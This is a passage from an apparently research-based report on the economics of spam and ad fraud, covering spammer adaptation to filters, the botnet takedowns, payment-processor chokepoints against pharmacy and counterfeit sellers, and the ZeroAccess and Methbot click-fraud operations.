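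Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classified 51 percent of the features as extinct and 31 percent as persistent. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman used their own, which also counted features as extinct if they hardly ever appeared. Both studies found that about half the features died out, but the similar results may be partly luck.

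*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) shows more of the filter's influence. The researchers ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. For each rule, they compared how common the targeted feature was before and after the filter began checking for it. The table gives some of the largest changes.

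| Feature | Year of rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name looks like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer's name is four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

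The features that disappeared were easy to change. A spammer could correct a date or stop using capitals by editing the mailing program once. Of the ten persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identified itself, and these probably revealed that the mail came from hijacked home computers. Spammers could not easily give up those computers, because they made the mail so cheap to send. But botnets were also growing over these years, so the features might have become more common regardless of the filter. SpamAssassin also adds up points from many rules before it rejects a message, so a spammer could keep a feature that added only a few points and still get through.

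Spam disguises did not always decline soon after a filter added a rule against them. One group of disguises, which hid words from filters by misusing the code that formats a message, spread in 2003 and began to decline at the end of that year. SpamAssassin had no rule for it until June 2004, though other filters may have caught it first. Illegal characters in the subject line became less common only after 2008, five years after the rule against them appeared.

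As a set, each year's spam tricks went out of date quickly. The January 2007 release of SpamAssassin, the best of the six, recognised more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006 but less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007. Spammers only needed a trick to work briefly. In the Storm study, most visits to the pharmacy site came within a day of the message being sent.

Many spammers did not adapt. About 20 percent of the spam in 2010 was an old-fashioned kind that even early filter releases usually caught, and almost half was a newer kind that the two latest releases caught 99 percent of the time. The archive came from spam traps, which are addresses set up to collect junk mail, so it records what people sent whether or not it reached anyone. These senders put up with having their mail blocked. Bandwidth was free and plenty of inboxes were badly protected, so they had little reason to pay a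 programmer to find a new way to disguise their spam.

### The rise and fall of image spam

Image spam put the advertisement in a picture, where filters that searched for suspicious words could not read it. Kaspersky reported that spammers had tried this in 2003 and 2004, but that it was unpopular because the pictures were expensive to generate. They took it up in 2006, once filters had become quicker at catching ordinary text. Under the investment rule, image spam became worth the expense because the next-best option, ordinary text, had become less effective.

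Image spam did not stay worthwhile for long. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) estimated that it made up nearly 52 percent of spam at its peak in January 2007, 37 percent in March, 27 percent in April and 14.5 percent in June. Spam's share of all email was about 65 percent in June, in line with earlier months, so the people sending pictures had evidently switched to other methods. Some linked to a picture on a website. Others put the picture in a PDF attachment, and one version of this went to more than 30 million people in ten days. According to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*, PDF spam peaked at almost 20 percent of all spam but lasted only about ten weeks, falling below 1 percent by the end of August. Ordinary text and formatted messages made up much of the difference.

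An evasion technique that spammers had abandoned could become useful again. IBM recorded brief returns of image spam in October 2008 and April 2009, when it reached about 13 percent of all spam, and another in December 2013. The 2013 senders used the same image for six days on average, whereas earlier senders had slightly altered each copy. IBM guessed that they expected filters to be unprepared after so long. There is some evidence that filters did become less prepared for old techniques. SpamAssassin's 2009 release added 92 rules and dropped 253, and Guerra and colleagues saw a rise in 2010 in spam that an older release recognised better. They suggested that spammers had noticed the gap.

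### McColo and Rustock

Filters left the botnets running, so some defenders went after the servers that controlled them. McColo was a hosting company in California that rented space to the operators of several large botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributed more than 75 percent of the world's spam to McColo's customers. In November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of what it was hosting.

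Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70 percent after the McColo shutdown. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of spam sources, measured a fall of about 60 percent in attempted deliveries, while other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus attributed the low figures to the fact that many mail systems checked a blacklist before they counted anything, and McColo's botnets were already on the blacklists. Much of the mail that disappeared would therefore never have reached an inbox. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge studied the mail arriving at one internet provider and found that some customers noticed much less change than others.

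One expert quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* expected spam to recover within about a week, as the operators found new hosts. Spam began to rise after two weeks but took four months to recover fully. Google reported that by late January it had grown 156 percent since November, which would put it at about 77 percent of its old level. If the recovery was steady, spammers lost about six weeks' worth of mail.

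McColo was therefore a chokepoint for only a few months. The operators had lost their control servers but still had their infected computers. When McColo briefly got back online through another company, its botnets resumed sending spam within the few hours before that connection was cut too. Google's security team also saw signs that operators were changing their methods to survive another shutdown, according to eWeek. When a second hosting company, 3FN, went offline in June 2009, spam fell by only about 30 percent and soon began to grow again.

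Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) estimates that the Rustock botnet had about a million computers. Its spam mostly advertised online pharmacies. On March 16, 2011, dozens of its control servers stopped responding almost simultaneously (Krebs on Security, 2011), and Microsoft then announced that it had led the shutdown. Symantec's count of spam fell from 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion within a week, according to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). Rival botnets, including Bagle, began sending more.

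This time, spam did not rebound. In late 2011 it made up 70.5 percent of email, its lowest share since the month of the McColo shutdown, according to Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*. IT Pro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* reports that, within days of the operation, IBM predicted its effect would last.

One likely reason is that Rustock's operators lost infected computers as well as servers. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports that Microsoft's count of infected machines fell from over 1.6 million in late March to roughly 700,000 in June. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the Storm botnet could infect 3,500 to 8,500 new computers a day. At that rate, rebuilding a network of a million would take about four to nine months, even if nobody cleaned any of the new machines in the meantime. Rustock may have spread faster or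 slower than Storm, but replacing its lost computers was a much larger job than renting new servers.

The market had also weakened before the shutdown. Symantec counted 230 billion spam messages a day in July 2010, so spam had fallen by more than three-quarters by March 2011. Even if Symantec changed how it counted in between, that is a much larger drop than the one after Rustock's shutdown. Spammers were rebuilding after McColo to serve a trade that still paid well, but after Rustock there may have been too little pharmacy business left to justify the work, especially once defenders began to go after the sellers' banks.

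### Did filters defeat spam?

Filters greatly helped people with Gmail or Hotmail accounts, but spammers did not quit. Spam still made up about 90 percent of all email in July 2010, after more than a decade of filtering.

Filters do not seem to explain the later decline either. Pharmacy advertisements fell from 64.2 percent of spam at the end of 2010 to 35.5 percent in late 2011. If all other spam had stayed level, that change would have required pharmacy spam to fall by nearly 70 percent. Better filters should have hurt sellers of fake watches and casino games too. The loss of Rustock, or trouble among the pharmacies, would explain a fall concentrated in one product much better.

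Wang, Irani and Pu's *Is Email Business Dying?*, a study of fifteen years of spam, still called spam a persistent problem, although some people took its falling volume as a sign that the business was dying. It also pointed out that social networks were exposed to spam. Spammers may have moved to phishing, social media or text messages rather than quit. In 2007 Symantec saw scams and fraud rise from 9 to 14 percent of spam between March and June while health products fell from 23 to 13 percent, so senders could evidently change products within months. The demand for solved Twitter CAPTCHAs that Nguyen and colleagues recorded in 2023 shows that bulk abuse was thriving outside email. Neither result shows that the same people moved, since pharmacy spammers may have retired while newcomers opened fake Twitter accounts.

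Fraudsters who take a large sum from each victim would probably gain more than pharmacy spammers from replacing bulk mail with individually written messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model can write a different message to each recipient for $100 per million messages. A pharmacy spammer earning Storm's commission of about $4 per million messages would lose money, and Storm's templates already made every message slightly different for free. A fraudster who takes $1,000 from each victim would need only one success in 10 million messages to cover the cost of writing them.

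## Email spam: cutting off card payments

The spammers who advertised online pharmacies rarely owned them. By 2010 most worked on commission for an affiliate programme, which designed the website, took the payment, had a supplier post the goods and dealt with complaints. The advertisers, called affiliates, attracted customers through email spam, rigged search results or hacked websites. They usually earned 30 to 40 percent of each sale, somewhat less than the half that Kanich and colleagues assumed for Storm.

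This division of labour made the business hard to disrupt. If a filter blocked one affiliate's mailings, the programme lost only that affiliate's sales, and hundreds of others were trying different methods at their own expense. If a programme closed, its affiliates could advertise for another. But every sale in a programme went through the same few payment accounts.

### Following the money to the bank

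*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything a spam sale depended on, from the link in the email to the delivery of the goods. In one example, a botnet called Grum sent an advertisement for Viagra with a link to a Russian web address. A computer in China directed visitors to the shop, which was hosted in Brazil, and the payment page was hosted in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and a parcel from a supplier in India arrived ten days later.

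The researchers collected almost a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They identified 45 affiliate programmes selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software, and attempted 120 purchases, 76 of which reached a bank and were approved. The company that issued their Visa cards gave them records of which bank had handled each payment, and only 13 banks appeared in them.

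Three of the banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods advertised in spam, and one of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled over 60 percent. Levchenko and colleagues could not buy from every site, so they assumed that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, as nearly all their purchases suggested. They weighted each programme by the amount of spam that advertised it, so a heavily advertised programme with few sales would count for more than its sales justified.

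Other parts of the business also depended on a few suppliers. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains (web addresses). But a seller who lost a domain could buy another for under $1 in bulk, and rented servers started at about $30 a month. Savage (2013) explained in a set of slides that replacing most of a spammer's resources costs less than the profit expected from them, so shutting down websites is unlikely ever to work. The bank account was the one major exception on his list.

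To accept cards, a seller needs a merchant account at a bank, which collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. If a customer disputes a charge months later and the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank has to cover the refund. Many banks therefore refuse risky businesses such as online pharmacies. Those that accept them charge higher fees and commonly withhold 10 percent of the seller's income for 90 to 180 days, which is called a holdback. A seller can lose the entire holdback after a complaint of criminal activity.

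Merchant accounts looked like a chokepoint because banks were much harder to replace than domains. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a seller can replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars, but a seller that loses its bank may forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars in holdback and spend weeks arranging a replacement. As far as Levchenko and colleagues could find, even middlemen who let sellers use the middlemen's bank accounts took at least five days to set one up. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after their study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to them.

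### Little profit to spare

The owners of two Russian pharmacy businesses fell out, and people on or close to each side leaked the other's records. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues used the leaks to reconstruct the finances of three affiliate programmes: GlavMed and its sister SpamIt on one side, and RX-Promotion on the other. The records cover more than $185 million in sales. They are probably genuine, since the researchers had bought from all three programmes and found all their orders in the data.

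RX-Promotion's own balance sheets give the most detail. The table covers March to September 2010.

| Item | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.8 million | 100% |
| Commissions to affiliates | $3.0 million | 38.1% |
| Goods and shipping | $1.4 million | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | $1.0 million | 13.2% |
| Domains, servers and hosting | $180,000 | 2.3% |
| Fines | $107,000 | 1.4% |
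| Other costs | $870,000 | 11.1% |
| Profit | $1.3 million | 16.3% |

Domains and servers, which defenders had spent years shutting down, cost RX-Promotion very little. If shutdowns had doubled that expense, the programme would still have kept 14 percent of its revenue as profit, compared with about 3 percent if the cost of payment processing had doubled. In a comment on an article at Krebs on Security (2012), Savage wrote that the rates banks charged on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled.

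Losing an account could cost far more than higher fees. RX-Promotion took in about $1.1 million a month, almost all through one payment company. If that company had held back 10 percent for 180 days, it would have held about $670,000 at any time, more than three and a half months of RX-Promotion's profit. RX-Promotion lost card processing for one group of products, controlled drugs such as oxycodone. Its sales fell, it paid large fines, and its average commission rose because affiliates had earned lower commissions on those drugs. As a result, the programme lost money in at least one month. GlavMed and SpamIt had only slightly more room to absorb such losses, since their operator put their profit at 10 to 20 percent of revenue.

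An interruption in payments could also drive away the best affiliates. In all three programmes, the top 10 percent of affiliates brought in 75 to 90 percent of the revenue, and they could easily switch to a competitor. Cards accounted for about 96 percent of revenue at GlavMed and SpamIt, and Visa alone for 67 percent, so other payment methods could not have kept those affiliates in business for long.

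### Complaints to Visa

In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines and set stricter conditions for banks that served them. If a site was copying a company's brand, the company could buy something from the site and send Visa the evidence. Visa then identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face a fine. From November 2011, brand owners used this procedure against many of the programmes that McCoy and colleagues were already studying.

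The researchers attempted 676 orders over about two years from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 that sold pirated software, and 429 of the orders succeeded. They also obtained the dates and targets of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes, so they could compare accounts that drew a complaint with those that did not. This was a natural experiment in which the brand owners picked the targets, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

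In all but a few cases, a seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Outcome | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
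| Paid through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further successful order | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Pharmacies that drew a complaint usually had to find a different bank, but they were no more likely to stop selling than other pharmacies. Software sellers that drew a complaint stopped about twice as often as those that didn't, though that comparison is based on only six accounts. The accounts without complaints are also an imperfect baseline, because Visa's new rules affected them too.

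The sellers' own messages provide stronger evidence that the complaints hurt software programmes. At the end of November 2011, the programme OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Within weeks, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Orders that had gone through four banks were now spread across eleven new ones, and many failed. Software sellers refused 105 of the researchers' 235 orders over the whole study, and began refusing them in large numbers around this time.

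A single large software company made these complaints, first against every software programme and then against each new account they opened. In the investment rule, a new account was an evasion with a high setup cost, C, and the company kept shortening the account's useful life, T. Banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take on a seller who was certain to bring them another complaint. One of the four original banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, failed in the same month for unrelated reasons, which must have added to the disruption. But two of the others also stopped handling these sales, and a bank failure in Latvia would not explain why sellers had so much trouble elsewhere.

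The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were larger and more profitable. PharmCash, a medium-sized programme, lost accounts at two banks, one in Mauritius and one in Georgia, after complaints in November 2011. It opened a new account at each bank, lost both after another round of complaints, and moved to two banks in China. The manager of another programme, quoted by Krebs on Security, said that Visa was imposing fines of $25,000 for every domain that used a brand name such as Viagra, and that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some banks stopped taking pharmacy payments, and others approved almost none. By October 2012, according to Savage, two of the pharmacy programmes in the study, CashAdmin and RxCashCow, had more or less shut down.

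### Which sellers could adapt

Brand owners needed a successful purchase to find out which bank a seller used, so pharmacies tried to screen out test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes at some point phoned customers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a copy of a driving licence, a bank card or a prescription, or refused cards from issuers they associated with investigators. Many real customers disliked these checks. After RxCashCow began asking new customers for photo ID, one affiliate complained that sales to new customers had dropped to zero, and another complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through.

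Some programmes accepted orders only from existing customers. In the earlier leaked records, repeat orders made up at most 30 percent of sales, so a programme with this rule could expect to lose most of its revenue. A new programme would have had no existing customers to sell to. The researchers never received a confirmation call from a software seller, which suggests that those sellers did not think screening customers by phone was worth the trouble.

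Another option was to keep several accounts open. The programme 33Drugs used four banks at once, so losing one did not stop its sales. Mailien used one account at a time, which was cheaper, but it could not take the researchers' orders while switching. Size alone does not explain the difference, since in 2010 Mailien was among the most heavily advertised programmes and 33Drugs appeared in very little spam. Extra accounts could also be hard to keep. GlavMed and SpamIt tried 21 payment companies, and almost half never handled a significant volume.

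Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand, and a few sellers took advantage of this. Two programmes that sold software removed the complaining company's products, went on selling everyone else's, and kept their accounts despite several complaints. Pharmacies tried something similar by selling sildenafil citrate instead of Viagra, but customers who did not recognise the name might not buy it. Pharmacies risked losing many customers by giving up their best-known brands, whereas a programme selling software could drop one manufacturer and still have a full catalogue.

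Other sellers hid what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90 percent of pharmacy payments had the right one, since a false code could bring a large fine. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for attention, sellers increasingly coded payments as cosmetics or groceries, and nearly 70 percent had the wrong code in the last two months of the study. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Such accounts were easier to set up than honest pharmacy accounts but also easier to lose, because many banks closed them as soon as they found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

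### Did the sellers simply move?

Most of the pharmacy accounts that drew complaints were followed by an account at another bank, but moving was expensive. McCoy and colleagues estimate that a programme could forfeit more than $1 million in holdback when it left a bank, on top of the sales it lost in the meantime. A business that keeps 10 to 20 percent of its revenue cannot change banks often.

The complaints probably had less effect on the volume of spam. The pharmacies' share of spam had already dropped sharply by late 2011, and the complaints began only that November. Banks had put some pressure on pharmacies earlier. DnB Nord in Latvia, for example, closed almost all of its accounts of this kind in February 2011. Nobody has measured how much of the fall in spam such closures caused.

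The sceptic's case is stronger for fake luxury goods. After *Priceless*, its lead author, Damon McCoy, made more than 300 purchases from counterfeit shops, and 97 percent of the payments went through three Chinese banks. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* lists medicines and fake luxury goods among the main products advertised through spam. Michigan Public's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (2016) reports that the banks closed accounts when Visa complained, but the sellers soon came back, often with the same web address and bank.

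These sellers depended on as few banks as the spammers of 2010 did, but they could get a new account much more easily. Visa's fines on banks rose from $5,000 to $200,000 for repeat offenders, a small sum for banks of that size. McCoy said Visa could not press the banks too hard because they did a lot of legitimate business and gave Visa access to a huge market. Such a chokepoint helps defenders only if someone can persuade the supplier to stop serving the seller.

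The brand owners' trade association told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that since 2012 it had helped shut down more than 4,900 accounts that had processed payments for 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, so one closure could interrupt payments to many shops. The association did not say how many of those shops were soon taking payments again.

Sharing accounts had also become a business. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a talk by McCoy (2016), described specialists who sold card processing to counterfeit shops and had become essential to the shops' profits as complaints increased. APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks* reports that these specialists were skilled at setting up shell companies and bank accounts, and that they tried to detect and block test purchases. They could spread the cost of a new account across dozens of shops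 that could not have afforded it alone, much as a toolmaker can sell one evasion to many buyers.

A seller without such help could be easy to catch. LegitScript's *Transaction Laundering* (2023), a guide from a company that monitors online merchants, describes a dealer in the stimulant modafinil who opened accounts in his own name until he could get no more. He then used his friends' names, but because they all lived in the same small town, LegitScript's analysts recognised each new account.

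### Paying without cards

A seller who lost card payments could also ask customers to pay another way. Pharmacies tried bank transfers, Western Union and cash on delivery. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues reported in 2012 that neither had worked. Savage wrote at Krebs on Security that when a seller lost Visa, its sales typically fell by a factor of ten, because American customers would not use an unfamiliar payment method.

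A service called vDOS, which knocked websites offline for a fee, provides more detailed evidence about Bitcoin. In 2015, researchers and PayPal began closing the accounts that such services used to take payments. After that, a service's PayPal account lasted about three and a half days on average, according to Krebs on Security (2015). More than half a dozen services moved to Bitcoin and ended up with far fewer active customers. A hacker later leaked the vDOS database, and *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, uses it to examine what happened to the service's income.

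vDOS had been earning more than $42,000 a month at its peak. Krebs on Security (2017) reports that by August 2015 its monthly PayPal income had fallen by $12,458, or 44 percent, while its Bitcoin income had risen by $6,360, so Bitcoin replaced about half of the loss. The owners then tried other companies that could process cards, but most soon closed the accounts. Income from these companies fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 the following June. By July 2016 vDOS took only Bitcoin, and its total income had dropped to just over $20,000 a month. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that customers who had paid by PayPal or card were unlikely to switch.

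An anonymous reader objected in a comment on the Krebs article that PayPal had been seizing much of the money, so $20,000 in Bitcoin could have been worth more to the owners than $42,000 paid mostly through PayPal. The leaked records list what customers paid, which may well be more than the owners kept. But the number of attacks also fell by about 40 percent, so vDOS had evidently lost a lot of business.

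These figures are ten years old, and more people now know how to use cryptocurrency, so a similar service might lose fewer customers today. But the ability to take cards was still worth paying for in 2023. LegitScript reported that criminals were increasingly selling hidden card processing as a service, and illegal shops would have little reason to buy it if their customers were happy to pay in Bitcoin.

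Savage expected ransomware gangs and sellers of drugs such as oxycodone to manage without card payments. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, and fear can make victims learn an unfamiliar way to pay. People who badly want a drug will also go to the trouble. When Visa and Mastercard cut off online casinos, determined gamblers found other ways to pay, but the casinos lost their casual American customers.

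## Ad fraud: fake clicks, fake viewers and fake websites

Unlike a pharmacy that advertised through spam, an ad fraudster doesn't need to find buyers or a bank that will take their cards. Advertisers already pay websites to show their ads, so the fraudster poses as a website, or as a company that sells space on websites, and uses software to fake the audience. The money arrives as an ordinary payment from another advertising company.

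### Who earns money from a fake click

Search advertisers mostly pay per click, while video advertisers usually pay per thousand views. Many of these ads appear on other companies' websites. Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, explain that when someone clicks on a search ad on a partner's website, the search engine typically keeps 30 percent of the advertiser's payment and gives the partner the rest. The partner can bring in smaller websites and pay them part of its share, and those websites can do the same. The researchers found chains of up to 13 web domains. The search engine deals with the first company in the chain and may never learn that the others exist.

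Suppose an advertiser pays $1 for a click. The search engine keeps 30 cents and gives the rest to a partner, which passes 70 percent of its share (an invented figure) to a smaller site. The partner keeps 21 cents and the smaller site gets 49. If the partner drops the smaller site because its clicks look fake, the partner loses 21 cents a click. Pearce and colleagues suspected that many companies in these chains were complicit, because all of them made money from fraud. The researchers doubted that requiring companies to identify their suppliers would help, since the companies would have little reason to enforce the rule.

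Visa could fine a bank that took payments for a fake pharmacy, whereas an obscure advertising middleman risked losing a contract and could often rejoin the same network through a different partner. Well-known publishers had more to lose, but some unknowingly passed on fake clicks because their suppliers had mixed them with real ones.

Search engines did have one defence that did not require them to identify the fraudster. They lowered the price of clicks from websites whose visitors rarely bought anything, which the industry calls smart pricing. Pearce and colleagues give the example of two websites that each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, ten of whom make a purchase. One of the sites also sends 100 fake clicks. Its share of clicks that lead to a purchase, called the conversion rate, is therefore 5 percent instead of 10, and the search engine halves the price of its clicks. In this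 simplified version,

payment = clicks × normal price × (site's conversion rate ÷ normal conversion rate)

The site's conversion rate is its purchases divided by its clicks, so the number of clicks cancels out:

payment = purchases × normal price ÷ normal conversion rate

A website could then send a million fake clicks and earn nothing extra. In practice, smart pricing also uses other features and is much less exact. Even after the discount, the ad network that worked with Pearce and colleagues charged 10 to 30 cents for each click from the fraudulent sources they studied.

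### Measuring ZeroAccess

Those sources got their clicks from ZeroAccess, a botnet that had infected an estimated 1.9 million computers by August 2013. Microsoft (2013) counted more than 800,000 of them active on any given day. In 2010 its operators used the botnet mainly to sell fake antivirus software, which frightened people into paying to remove infections that did not exist. In 2011 they switched to click fraud and Bitcoin mining, shortly before a crackdown closed most fake antivirus schemes.

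By 2013 ZeroAccess used two programs for click fraud. One opened web pages in a hidden window and clicked on the ads. When the computer's owner searched for something and clicked on a result, the other program sent them to an advertiser's website instead. This second program was much harder for an ad network to detect, because a real person had made the search and might even buy something.

Pearce and colleagues used an attempt to shut the botnet down to find out who was selling these clicks. On December 5, 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that told infected computers which ads to click. The ad network's records from the days before and after showed that clicks from some sellers stopped or fell sharply within the hour. Many of those sellers saw their clicks jump again when the botnet's operators sent out new instructions. Honest sellers can also lose traffic suddenly when an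 advertiser's budget runs out, so the researchers checked how many of each seller's clicks came from parts of the internet where they knew of infected computers. They picked out about 2,000 suspicious sellers, examined each by hand, and were confident that 54 were selling the botnet's clicks.

Their estimate for the whole botnet builds on those 54 sellers.

| Step | Fake clicks per day |
|---|---|
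| The 54 sellers | 100,000 |
| Doubled to include other suspicious sellers in the same ad network | 200,000 |
| Multiplied by five to include other ad networks | 1,000,000 |

At 10 cents a click, that comes to $100,000 a day. The researchers considered the first row very solid and the total a best guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. The multiplier of five comes from a sample of 1,766 ads that the botnet's servers supplied, 367 of which passed through the partner network. Different search terms might have given a different ratio. Pearce and colleagues note that the security company Sophos had estimated up to $2.7 million a month, or about $90,000 a day. eWeek's *ZeroAccess Botnet Takedown* attributes that monthly figure to Microsoft, which may have been repeating Sophos.

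Advertisers lost $100,000 a day, but the operators received less. If the search engine and two middlemen each kept 30 percent of what reached them, $34,000 would have been left. Even so, ZeroAccess was probably earning far more than the Storm botnet, whose pharmacy sales were $7,000 a day.

The program that redirected real people may have been meant to get around smart pricing. Sellers who relied on it more had somewhat higher conversion rates. But the 54 sellers still had conversion rates as low as a third of those in a random sample, and the ad network discounted their clicks. Pearce and colleagues conclude that the program failed if it was meant to avoid the discount, but succeeded if it was meant to avoid detection. In the second case, the operators adapted to the defence that could have cut them off and accepted the discount, which only lowered their prices.

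### "WHITE FLAG"

Microsoft and Europol had seized the servers that directed the fraud, but the infected computers could still pass instructions to one another without a central server. The operators used this to send out the addresses of new servers, and the fraud resumed within hours. According to Microsoft's account (Boscovich, *ZeroAccess criminals wave white flag*), the company's investigators saw the new addresses, and German police quickly tracked them down. The new servers were offline by the following morning, according to Krebs on Security (2013). The operators then sent one more update, which stopped the fraud and contained the words "WHITE FLAG".

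Two weeks after filing its lawsuit, Microsoft announced that the criminals appeared to have abandoned the botnet, and it asked the court to close the case so that the police could continue their investigation. The operators restarted the botnet on March 21, 2014, three and a half months after they had apparently abandoned it.

The operators returned with a version that clicked on ads automatically but no longer redirected real people. Ad networks had found the redirection harder to detect. Dell SecureWorks' *ZeroAccess botnet resumes click fraud activity after six month break* reports that the operators stopped again in July 2014, although Pearce and colleagues describe the botnet as still active that August, and restarted in January 2015. Over nine days that January, Dell SecureWorks counted 55,208 internet addresses taking part. It found no sign that the operators had tried to infect new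 computers since the shutdown.

If each remaining computer cost advertisers as much as before, the damage would have been about

$100,000 × 55,208 ÷ 800,000 = $6,900 a day

This figure is rough because an internet address is not the same as a computer and the two counts cover different periods. But it helps explain why the operators might restart the botnet without rebuilding it. They already had the infected computers and needed only a few servers to use them. Infecting another million would have cost much more, and the police had just found new servers in less than a day. In the investment rule, the shutdown reduced T and probably raised p. Because a restart would cost almost nothing, a small reward could still justify it.

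Nobody outside the group knows why the operators stopped. They may have feared arrest and waited for the police to lose interest, or they may have found something more profitable to do, as they had in 2011. Either explanation fits a pause better than a permanent exit. An analyst looking at the botnet in January 2014 would have concluded that its operators had quit, but if Dell SecureWorks has the dates right, it was active in April and inactive again that autumn. A provider that sees an attacker disappear for a few weeks still knows little about whether the attacker will return, especially if the attacker's tools still work.

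Click fraud also continued without ZeroAccess. Dell SecureWorks found that the operators of Ramdo, another click-fraud botnet, were still maintaining and distributing it in early 2016. There is no evidence Ramdo took over ZeroAccess's customers, but advertisers were evidently still paying for fake clicks.

### What Methbot earned

Methbot's operators used rented servers instead of infected computers. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, a Russian named Aleksandr Zhukov ran a company called Media Methane from September 2014 to December 2016. Other advertising companies paid Media Methane to place video ads on websites. It loaded the ads on blank pages instead and claimed that the pages belonged to more than 6,000 real publishers, including *The New York Times*.

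Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in Texas and the Netherlands to act as viewers. He also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them falsely so that the servers appeared to be home computers. He hired programmers to make the servers behave like people who moved a mouse, paused videos and had Facebook accounts. The servers also had to get past CAPTCHAs, but this cost so little that it can hardly have affected the decision to invest.

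This was a much more elaborate operation than ZeroAccess, and early reports suggested that it was also far more profitable. White Ops, a company that sells fraud detection, discovered Methbot and estimated that it was earning $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day. Krebs on Security explains that White Ops took the number of views Methbot could produce and multiplied it by an average price of $13 per thousand. For 300 million views a day,

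300,000 × $13 = $3.9 million a day

Prosecutors said advertisers and other companies paid more than $7 million over about 27 months, or roughly $8,500 a day on average. White Ops's lowest daily estimate for Methbot is about 300 times that.

Comparing a peak with an average could explain some of the difference, and prosecutors may have counted only the payments they could prove. But they also traced Zhukov's bank accounts and found that his 75 percent share was more than $4.8 million, which implies total proceeds of about $6.4 million. Zhukov argued on appeal that the court had overstated both the losses and the amount he had to forfeit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2023) found no error that would change the result.

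MarTech's *White Ops reports biggest ad fraud botnet found yet* gives White Ops' count of Methbot's equipment as 800 to 1,200 servers and 571,904 addresses. Both numbers are lower than those given at Zhukov's sentencing, so White Ops did not exaggerate the equipment. Its mistake was probably to assume that Methbot could sell every view it could produce. A security company can observe an attacker's equipment fairly well but usually has to guess at the attacker's sales.

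Estimates of what Methbot cost have a similar problem. Engadget's *Large-scale ad fraud ring is stealing millions of dollars a day* (2016) reported that the operation may have cost up to several hundred thousand dollars a day. At $200,000 a day, Zhukov would have spent the entire $7 million in income in five weeks. If his $4.8 million was what he had left after expenses, then the servers, addresses, programmers and partners cost around $2.2 million, or about $80,000 a month, compared with an average income of $260,000 a month.

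Renting servers also limited what Zhukov could lose. He could start with a few, add more as the money came in and stop paying for them if an ad network caught him. He could not recover what he had paid the programmers. Most of the expense was probably a monthly bill that the fraud itself covered, so an analyst who saw 2,000 servers could overestimate how much he had risked to evade detection.

### 3ve and its specialist

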